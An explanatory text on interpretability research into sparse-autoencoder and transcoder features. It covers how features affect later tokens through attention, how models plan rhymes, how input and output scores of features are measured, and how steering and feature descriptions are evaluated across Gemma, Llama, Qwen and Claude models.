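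The base64 features show that whether the kinds match can depend on how finely we describe them. In A/1, the feature A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters in base64 and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. The two promote largely the same tokens, except that A/1/2364 has much lower logit weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which merges neighboring digits into one token. The characters 8 and 9 in a row become the token 89, so a token consisting of a single digit is never followed by another digit. Both features continue base64 with more base64, but the digit feature continues a digit with something that isn't a digit. (The third feature, A/1/1544, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.)

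Pinning A/2/12310 at a high value would push the model towards 19 at every step, even though nothing normally keeps the feature on after the first step. Repetition in a pinned sample is therefore not evidence that a feature sustains itself. A better test would be to pin the feature for one token, release it, and check whether it stays active on the text that follows.

### Attention as a route to later tokens

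In a model with several layers, later attention blocks can read what a feature has added to the residual stream at an earlier position. Suppose that feature $i$ adds $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the stream at position $s$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is now a direction in the residual stream. An attention head at a later position $t$ gives each position up to and including $t$ a weight, copies information from them in proportion, and applies a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ to the result. If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, the feature's contribution at position $t$ is

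$$a_{ts}\, f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i W_{OV}$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$. For example, let the feature have an activation of 6 and the attention weight be 0.5, and suppose the head turns each unit it receives into 0.4 logits for AGT. The logit of AGT then rises by 1.2 at position $t$, which multiplies its odds by 3.3. This could happen a hundred tokens later, at many positions at once, and without any AGT having appeared in between.

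A feature can also change the attention weights themselves and so determine where a head looks. The formula above leaves this effect out.

Only attention heads in layers after the feature can read its contribution. As Jacopin notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), no attention follows the last MLP layer of a deep model, so steering a feature there changes only the prediction made at that position, as in transformer A.

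Researchers can separate the effect carried by attention from the effect of generating different tokens by keeping the text fixed. If they change a feature at one token, leave the following tokens as they are, and the prediction at a later position changes, attention must have carried the effect there. When the model generates freely, the two effects mix, because a different token at one step changes the input to all later steps.

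### Copy heads and "say X" features

Some attention heads, called copy heads, help the model produce text that matches a feature active at an earlier position. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025) describes them using pairs of related features. If X is a feature that detects some property, say(X) makes the model produce an output that triggers X. Where X was active at an earlier position, a copy head adds say(X) at the current one.

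In these terms, a self-exciting feature in transformer A is both X and say(X). In a deeper model, the two can be separate features connected by an attention head. Feature X might then have no logit weight on tokens of its own kind and still make them more probable later. The logit lens would not show this effect, because it measures only the direct path from the feature to the output.

An induction head is a more selective copy head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a passage contains GCC followed by AGT, and GCC then appears again. An earlier head has marked the position of AGT with prev(GCC), a feature indicating that the previous token was GCC. At the second GCC, the induction head attends to the position with this mark and adds the "say" feature for AGT. A model may therefore continue a DNA sequence by repeating parts of it, and the same mechanism would work equally well for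 a repeated surname.

The update also explains an older test for copying. Elhage and colleagues took the matrix that maps a token's embedding through a head to the logits, and treated positive eigenvalues as a sign that the head copies. If a head mostly sends each feature X to its own say(X), this matrix has large positive entries along its diagonal, which tends to produce positive eigenvalues. The update describes what the researchers expect the weights to look like and reports no new experiments on them. Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's early thoughts at a lab meeting.

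### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known experiment on features that affect a much later token concerns rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen a rhyming word only at the end of the line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line.

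The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features instead of an SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder has sparse features, an encoder and a decoder. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The researchers then estimated which features had contributed to "rabbit" and how these features had influenced one another.

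Important parts of the path ran through the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" contributed to features on the newline for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn contributed to features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They intervened at one position at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline. If these features had worked by promoting the next token, the intervention would have worked best at the position just before the last word. Because the rest of the line was unchanged, the intervention at the newline could only have affected the last word through attention.

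The "green" feature is active on the word "green" and its misspellings in many contexts, so it seems to be an ordinary feature for a word. Adding it several words before the end of a line made the model more likely to end the line with "green". This resembles the DNA feature's effect, except that the matching token comes much later.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. When the model could rewrite the whole line, the feature influenced the ending through both attention and the text, since it shaped the early words and those words made the planned ending more natural.

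In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The intervention often overrode the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the listed successes ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature partly represents the animal as well as the word.

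Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or the model did not plan. Outside researchers also can't inspect the model or the transcoder used in the experiment. Several groups have since looked for the same effect in open models.

### Where other models store the rhyme

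In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui used activation patching, a method that needs no features. They paired couplets whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on one couplet, replaced the model's vector at one position with the vector from the other couplet, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other couplet's word. They used five pairs, with 20 samples for each.

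The table gives the share of lines with the other rhyme when they replaced the vectors of all layers at once:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing every layer's vector at the last word is almost the same as replacing the word itself, so the high numbers in that column are expected. But the newline is the same token in both couplets, so an effect there must come from information that the model computed from the first line, stored at the newline and used later. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B showed a clear effect at the newline.

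In that model, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information to the newline. Three of them place between 95% and 99% of their attention on the last word of the first line. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads carried from that word to the newline, 57% of the lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best single layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

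The other large models have information about the rhyme at the newline. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, predicted the rhyming word better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. But in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, changing the newline hardly affected the rhyme. As with the activations of the DNA feature, the presence of information doesn't show that the model uses it.

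Patching replaces a whole vector, so it can't show whether any single feature is responsible. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a candidate in Gemma 2 9B, SAE feature 5862 in layer 20. This feature is active on words that rhyme with "night", and steering with it makes the model produce that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it also tended to be active on the newline after the first line, where the rhyme is still to come, but not on the newline after the second, where the rhyme is already complete. The last word of the first line and the newline after it are also the two positions where steering can change the rhyme in this model.

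A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words, but its activation on the following newline is no higher than on words with a different rhyme. This agrees with the finding that steering at the newline doesn't change Llama's rhymes. The paper calls these observations suggestive. They also make it unlikely that size alone determines whether a model uses the newline, since Gemma 2 9B seems to use it and the larger Gemma 3 12B does not, although the two results come from different methods.

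A model can also leave the rhyme information at the end of the first line and retrieve it near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied transcoder features in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the models write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention heads back to the end of the first line. The heads copy the rhyming features from there, and these features raise the probability of a rhyming word.

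Hanna and Ameisen tested the rhyming features by changing their activations at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the features of another rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

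The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word of each line and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the altered line as after the original. So these features affect a later word, but they don't show the effect that Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude, where the planned rhyme shaped the words leading up to it.

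Planning over a shorter distance was easier to find. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where that was the correct article, so a feature for a word two tokens ahead influences the next token. The couplets also contained a few "say X" features that became active before X was due. Steering with these features in short children's stories often made the model write X, and the larger models sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night". The results depended heavily on the steering strength, and few outputs both made sense and contained X in a suitable context.

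### A strong effect on the next word and none on the rhyme

A feature that strongly promotes a word as the next token may have no effect on the probability of that word later in the text. Jacopin tested this in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public cross-layer transcoders. He searched the decoders for features that promote particular rhyming words, a method that favors features with a direct effect on the next token. He then steered with these features at the newline before the last line of a poem and let the model write that line.

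In Gemma 2 2B, the poems naturally rhymed with "about", and Jacopin suppressed that rhyme while adding a feature for "around". The injected word became the next token, the first word of the line, in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. The intervention had no clear effect on the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the original rhyme.

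The rhyme count alone is weak evidence of an effect on a distant token. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line that starts with "around" has that word in its context and may simply repeat it at the end. Excluding lines that ended in the injected word itself left counts of 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also excluded every line that contained the word anywhere, which reduced the steered count to zero, against 20 without steering. This last comparison is not very informative, because it leaves at most 17 of the steered lines to count.

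Keeping the text fixed avoids the problem. Jacopin took a line that the model had written without steering, steered at each position in turn, and measured the probability of the injected word at the end of the line. Steering at the newline left this probability close to its lowest level in all 36 runs, and the largest effect always came from a position inside the line. For these features, attention carried no measurable influence from the newline to the rhyme.

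The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. He replaced the newline's vectors at every layer with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could again be chance. The newline vectors of the two poems had a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so they contained some information about that word, but it had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

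## Input features and output features in deeper models

Jacopin picked features because they promote a particular next token. Many features in a deep model behave less predictably. Most features in a model with 26 or 42 layers are far from the output, unlike those of transformer A, and the layers in between can strengthen, cancel or transform a feature's contribution.

### What the later layers add

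Suppose a feature adds $f\,\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream after layer $L$. Write $\mathbf{g}_l$ for the output of a later layer $l$, with "on" and "off" for runs with and without the feature. At that position, the feature changes the final stream by

$$\Delta\mathbf{r} = f\,\mathbf{d} + \sum_{l>L}\big(\mathbf{g}_l^{\text{on}} - \mathbf{g}_l^{\text{off}}\big)$$

The logit lens covers only the first term. For example, a feature's direction might add 2 to the logit of "primary", while a later MLP layer responds to that direction by subtracting 2 from the logit of "primary" and adding 4 to the logit of "school". The logit lens would rank "primary" first, but the feature would actually leave the logit of "primary" unchanged and multiply the odds of "school" by about 55.

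Later attention layers complicate the reading further, because a feature can change where a head looks. A head computes a query vector at the position that is looking and a key vector at each position it could look at, and the dot product of the two determines the attention weight. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate from the weights how much each pair of features contributes to this dot product in the next layer. For feature $i$ at the looking position and feature $j$ at the other, the contribution per unit of each activation is

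$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are the features' directions after the head's query and key matrices, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors.

They then simulated a competition for attention among all the features of an SAE and flagged those that would give more than 95% of a head's attention to ten others. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of the features met this criterion for at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend on the simulation, since only a small fraction of the features compete in real text and the Llama SAEs are twice as large. The ablations provide firmer evidence. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a flagged feature changed the head's attention more than removing an unflagged one that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length.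 A flagged feature can therefore affect the model's computation even if its list of top tokens is meaningless.

The final layer norm is a smaller problem for rankings. For attention scores in Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng found that normalising each feature separately gave nearly the same ranking as not normalising, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across layers. Both rankings could still differ from the one the model's actual normalisation would give in context.

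### An input score and an output score

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov propose sorting features by role. An input feature mainly tracks the model's input text, and an output feature mainly affects which tokens the model produces. Each feature gets an input score and an output score, both computed using the same list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores for that feature.

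For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and pick the token in each sentence where its activation peaks. Calling these tokens $T$, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt to the feature they are testing. Among the 20 listed tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest, $\ell^*$. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

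$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank hardly matters for any token with a noticeable probability. In a vocabulary of 250,000, even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its $p$. An output score of 0.8 therefore means that strong steering gives one of the listed tokens a probability of about 0.8. The steered run also replaces the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and so loses the reconstruction error, which Templeton and colleagues had kept. That loss is unlikely to produce a high score by itself, since there is no particular reason it would favor the 20 listed tokens.

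Arad and colleagues drew 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. Their SAEs reconstruct the residual stream and have about 16,000 features each. In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, so they neither repeat the current token nor promote a listed token directly.

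Two of their examples show the difference, with continuations of the prompt "She saw a":

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Top logit-lens tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
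| Strong steering | "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary" | "hair" over and over |

Only the second feature's logit-lens list describes what the model writes, although both lists look equally clear. When the first feature is held at a high activation, the model continues as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a common next word. The researchers count the sentence about the teacher as showing no effect, though it may show a weak form of the same effect.

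The "hair" feature is not a matching feature either, at least for single tokens. Its input score of zero means that its activation never peaked on a token from its list. It may be active where "hair" is likely to come next, such as after a description of a face, but the score can't show this.

### Why early features seem to promote the word they detect

The logit lens shows "primary" for a feature that hardly promotes "primary" partly because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to look up a token's embedding at the start and to score that token at the end (tied embeddings). At the token "primary", the residual stream starts as the embedding of "primary". An early SAE has to reconstruct this stream, so a feature that detects the word will usually have a direction close to its embedding. The unembedding scores the direction against every token's embedding, so "primary" gets the highest score. This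 happens even if the later layers use the feature only as a record of the current word.

Llama 3.1 8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the same direction has no special reason to score highly on the word it came from. To compare the models, Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding, as in the logit lens, to find the tokens the feature promotes. They also multiplied its encoder direction by the token embeddings to find the tokens likely to activate the feature.

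A reading counted as semantic if it passed three tests. The ten highest-scoring tokens had to be similar in spelling and have similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 had to be concentrated on a few tokens. The threshold for each test was the median value in one chosen layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model for the decoder reading and near the start for the encoder reading.

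| Model | Embeddings | Semantic by decoder reading | Semantic by encoder reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Tied | High early, lower in the middle, high late; average 24% | Similar shape; average 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tied | High early, lower in the middle, high late; average 26% | Similar shape; average 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate | Near zero early, over 50% in the last layer; average 21% | Very high early, negligible after the first third; average 9% |

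In Llama, one reading shows which incoming tokens a feature detects, and the other shows which outgoing tokens it predicts. In Gemma, the same reading shows both, which explains why its curve has two high ends. The decoder reading of an early Gemma feature may therefore describe the feature's input.

The averages depend heavily on the thresholds. About half of Gemma's features passed under the decoder reading with the loosest cutoffs that Liu and Deng tried, and about a tenth passed with the strictest. The curves kept nearly the same shape, so the pattern across depth is more reliable than any percentage. Features for variants of one word are also more likely to pass the spelling test. A feature like A/0/341, which promotes both "denominator" and "latter" after "the" in mathematical text, would probably fail, although its effect is easy to describe.

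Comparing two model families can't isolate the effect of tied embeddings, because the models and their SAEs also differ in other ways. For example, the cosine similarity between a typical feature's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B but much lower in Llama. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, once with tied and once with separate matrices. The mechanism is simple, though, and it affects the input score of Arad and colleagues, who tested only Gemma 2. Their score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens in its decoder reading. In Llama, an early feature that perfectly detects "primary" could get an input score near zero, because "primary" might not appear in its decoder reading.

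### High scores on both sides

A feature that promotes tokens similar to those that activate it could score high on both measures. Such features seem to be rare in Gemma 2. When Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, most features lay close to one of the axes, and only a few scored high on both.

The hybrids they describe in detail do not simply repeat their own word:

- A feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it makes the model write "lenses".
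- A feature in layer 20 has "missions" at the top, with scores of 0.87 and 0.30. It makes the model write "statement".
- A feature in layer 17 has forms of "long" at the top, with scores of 0.87 and 0.35. It makes the model write "term".

"Lenses", "statement" and "term" are also on their features' lists, but further down. So a feature's input score can come from "contact" and its output score from "lenses". High scores on both measures establish that a feature promotes the kind of token that activates it only if the same tokens account for both.

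To check this pattern on more features, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with what chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The researchers computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the tokens that steering produced and the token at the top of the feature's list. The average PMI was negative for features with a high output score and a low input score. These features often produce the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. Features with high input scores had higher PMI whether or not their output scores were high, so steering them tends to produce words that commonly appear with the top token. The evidence is limited to the 100 to 200 word pairs per model that have precomputed PMI values.

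Like the hybrids, the DNA feature, A/1/2937, promotes what usually follows the text it detects, but these scores would be a poor test for a feature that covers such a broad class of tokens. Suppose its activation peaks equally often on each of the 64 possible triplets and the list $\ell$ contains 20 of them. Its input score is then $20/64 \approx 0.31$, even though it detects DNA perfectly. If steering moved all the probability to DNA and spread it evenly, each triplet would have a probability of only 1/64, for an output score of about 0.016. In practice, strong steering would exaggerate small differences in logit weight and concentrate the probability on fewer triplets, so the real score could be higher. Finding matching features for broad classes of tokens would require adding up probabilities over the whole class.

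### Choosing features for steering

The output score is useful if it predicts how a feature will affect longer texts. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts, generated up to 20 tokens per prompt, and counted how many of those tokens were on the feature's list. They tried 12 strengths and kept the one with the best balance between this count and fluency as judged by Gemma 2 9B. They excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average, because these often made the model repeat itself.

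Without feature selection, the steered texts contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. For features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average was between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised the average by around 0.4. Random subsets of the same sizes showed no clear improvement. Part of the gain comes from selecting proportionally more features from late layers, but among late-layer features the average still rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

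The score and the test are closely related, since both depend on how often the model produces the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, gives a more independent measure. Each concept comes with an SAE feature from layer 20 or 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for fitting the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

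| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction written by another language model | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit of the internal vectors | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Small trained changes to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction learned from labeled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | The average vector with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
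| SAE, AxBench's result | One feature per concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | One feature per concept | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | Only the features that pass | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the filtered features with AxBench's published results. Their own run without a filter scored higher than AxBench's, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the ratings from a language model vary. Comparing the filtered features with that run gives a better estimate of the filter's effect: filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

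At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1, which needs labeled examples of each concept. The paper also reports that at layer 20 they reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602; compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, it would be 87%. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features pass the filter, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. Asking for the concept in a prompt still works about twice as well. The results support choosing features by their measured effects, but they don't show that a suitable output feature exists for every concept.

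### Descriptions from what a feature does

The difference between inputs and outputs also affects the short descriptions by which researchers search for features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of producing them. In each, a language model, GPT-4o mini, writes the description from different evidence:

- **Activating inputs:** passages in which the feature is most active, along with some weaker examples.
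- **Vocabulary projection:** the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and the 50 it ranks lowest.
- **Token change:** the 20 tokens at each end of a ranking by measured change in logit. The researchers hold the feature at a high value on 32 random passages from the Pile and average the change for every token.

Token change includes the effects of all later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out.

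They then tested each description against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. A feature that stayed off on all ten sentences counted as a failure, so accuracy could fall well below 50%. For the output test, the researchers generated texts while holding the feature at several high values, and did the same for two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts best fitted the description, where random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

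The table gives the share of descriptions that passed, in percent, with the input test first and the output test second:

| Units described | Activating inputs | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
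| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 |

Descriptions from activating inputs did best on the input test in all four rows, but did worse than both alternatives on the output test in three of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say this pattern holds for every model and feature type, but Llama's residual-stream features are an exception. For those features, descriptions from activating inputs beat vocabulary projection on the output test and practically tied with token change.

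Including the later layers did not always help. Token change, which includes them, beat vocabulary projection on the output test for Gemma's MLP features and Llama's residual-stream features. In the other two rows, it scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. These scores are averages over all layers, and vocabulary projection did worse in early layers and improved towards the end of the model.

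Gemma's MLP features were difficult to describe from either their activating inputs or their effects on the output. Descriptions based on activating inputs identified the right texts 35.1% of the time, barely above guessing. The researchers suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer with. This wouldn't apply to A/1/2937, because transformer A has only one MLP layer.

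For Gemma's residual-stream features, descriptions based on combined evidence did better than those based on any single source. When GPT-4o mini was given the activating passages and both token lists, its descriptions passed 66.6% of the input tests and 64.9% of the output tests. For example, one feature is active on competitive business and financial text and promotes the concept of war. A label based on its inputs or its outputs alone would be incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

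They also manually compared descriptions from activating inputs with descriptions from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23% the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. The descriptions had passed both tests, so 41% may overstate how often the two kinds of description match in general. Similar descriptions are also a looser match than in the DNA feature, whose activating and promoted tokens consist of the same four letters.

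Promoted tokens sometimes activated a feature that had seemed never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features with no recorded activation and built prompts from lists of the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, a start marker and a single token from the lists were enough. This is a lenient test of whether the tokens that activate a feature match those it promotes, because each feature had about 1,600 attempts and the lists included suppressed tokens.

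### Removing features with a clear reading

Liu and Deng tested whether a clear decoder reading predicts a real effect by ablating features at their natural activations. They sampled 100 features that had passed all three semantic tests from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most strongly, cut off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of its top token changed.

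For comparison, they removed another feature from the same layer that had failed all three tests. It had to be active at the same position and have a decoder vector of nearly the same length, within 5%. Suitable partners existed for between 51 and 99 of the 100 features in each layer. The medians for some of the layers were:

| Model and layer | Change after removing the semantic feature | Change after removing its partner | Pairs in which the semantic feature had the larger effect |
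|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner. A change of 0.8 logits multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. For these features, the score of the top token in the logit-lens list depends on the feature when the model runs, even when many layers separate the feature from the output.

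The comparison favors the semantic features, because the measured token is the semantic feature's own top token and there is no particular reason to expect its partner to affect it. Liu and Deng therefore also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, which was again much larger for the semantic features. But they matched the partners by the length of the decoder vector, not by activation. The size of the contribution that an ablation removes is the product of that length and the activation, and a feature at its peak may well be more active than another that happens to be on at the same token. Some of the gap could therefore come from removing a larger contribution. The published medians are also absolute values, so they don't show how often the ablation lowered the token's logit, as the logit lens predicts it should.

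The effect at layer 5 of Gemma can be consistent with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers, because the effect is measured in logits and the output scores in probability. If an early feature detects "primary", its strongest prompt probably ends in "primary", so the ablation measures the feature's effect on the logit of a second "primary" in a row. That logit can change by 1.4 while the repetition remains very unlikely with or without the feature.

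These effects are larger than they would usually be because the prompts put every feature at its highest recorded activation. Most activations in ordinary text will be weaker. If the effect is proportional to the activation, a feature at a fifth of its peak in layer 20 would change its top token's logit by 0.16 instead of 0.82, altering the odds by about 17%.

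## Why similar-looking features can have different effects

Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activates it most strongly and measured its effect on its own top token. Two features can look alike in both respects and still affect the answer to a particular prompt differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe such a pair in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. Their post, part of Anthropic's Circuits Updates for May 2026, is as preliminary as the 2025 update on copy heads.

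### Two features for green

The prompt asks a model for the color of grass in one word. Two of the active features, labeled A and B, come from a cross-layer transcoder. They are active on the same token of the prompt and belong to similar middle layers. The examples that activate them most strongly are mostly computer code that deals with the color green, and the tokens they directly promote are all related to green. By these descriptions, both features promote the same concept they respond to.

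Inhibiting feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting feature A did not change it. The researchers also asked for the hex value of green, the six-digit code that web pages and programs use to specify the color. Inhibiting A changed that answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

A feature can affect the model's output probabilities even when inhibiting it leaves the answer unchanged. If inhibiting A had lowered the probability of "Green" from 0.99 to 0.80, the model would usually have given the same answer. The experiment shows that B matters more than A for the question about grass, and that A can change an answer when the question calls for a hex code. Whether inhibiting a feature changes the answer therefore depends on the prompt as well as the feature.

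### Connections to later features

A feature in the middle of a model affects the output largely through later features, so Goel and colleagues looked at which later features each green feature influences. They started with the virtual weight between two features, which is the direct effect of the earlier feature on the later one per unit of activation. Like a logit weight, it is calculated from the weights of the model and the transcoder, but it measures the effect on a later feature instead of a token.

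Virtual weights are subject to the same kind of interference as logit weights. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text, in which case the connection has no effect. The researchers therefore used a measure called TWERA, which weights each connection by how the two features activate together.

A simplified version multiplies each virtual weight by the earlier feature's average activation on text where the later feature is active. For example, feature A might have a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature that raises the probability of "green" and 0.3 to one that raises the probability of hex digits. If A's average activation is 0.2 where the "green" feature is active and 4 where the hex feature is active, the products are 0.1 and 1.2. The connection to hex digits now ranks first, despite its smaller virtual weight, because A is much more active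 where the hex feature is active.

In the real model, A's main connections lead to features that predict the next digits of a hex code or activate on code that sets a color. B's main connections lead to features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". This explains why B matters for the question about grass. The explanation depends on the text used to calculate the averages, since different text could change which connections rank highest.

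### Predicting which feature will change the answer

To test this on more examples, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behavior on a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. If the correct feature was in place $r$ out of $n$, its normalized rank was

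$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. The researchers varied the order in which they presented the candidates and averaged the results:

| Information given about each feature | Normalized rank | Average place in a group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Activating text and later features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
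| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |

The last column converts the scores to the correct feature's average rank in a group of four, where guessing would give 2.5. Compared with using the activating text alone, adding the tokens the feature promotes hardly improved the rank. Adding its connections to later features helped more, but using all the information still improved the rank by only about 0.3.

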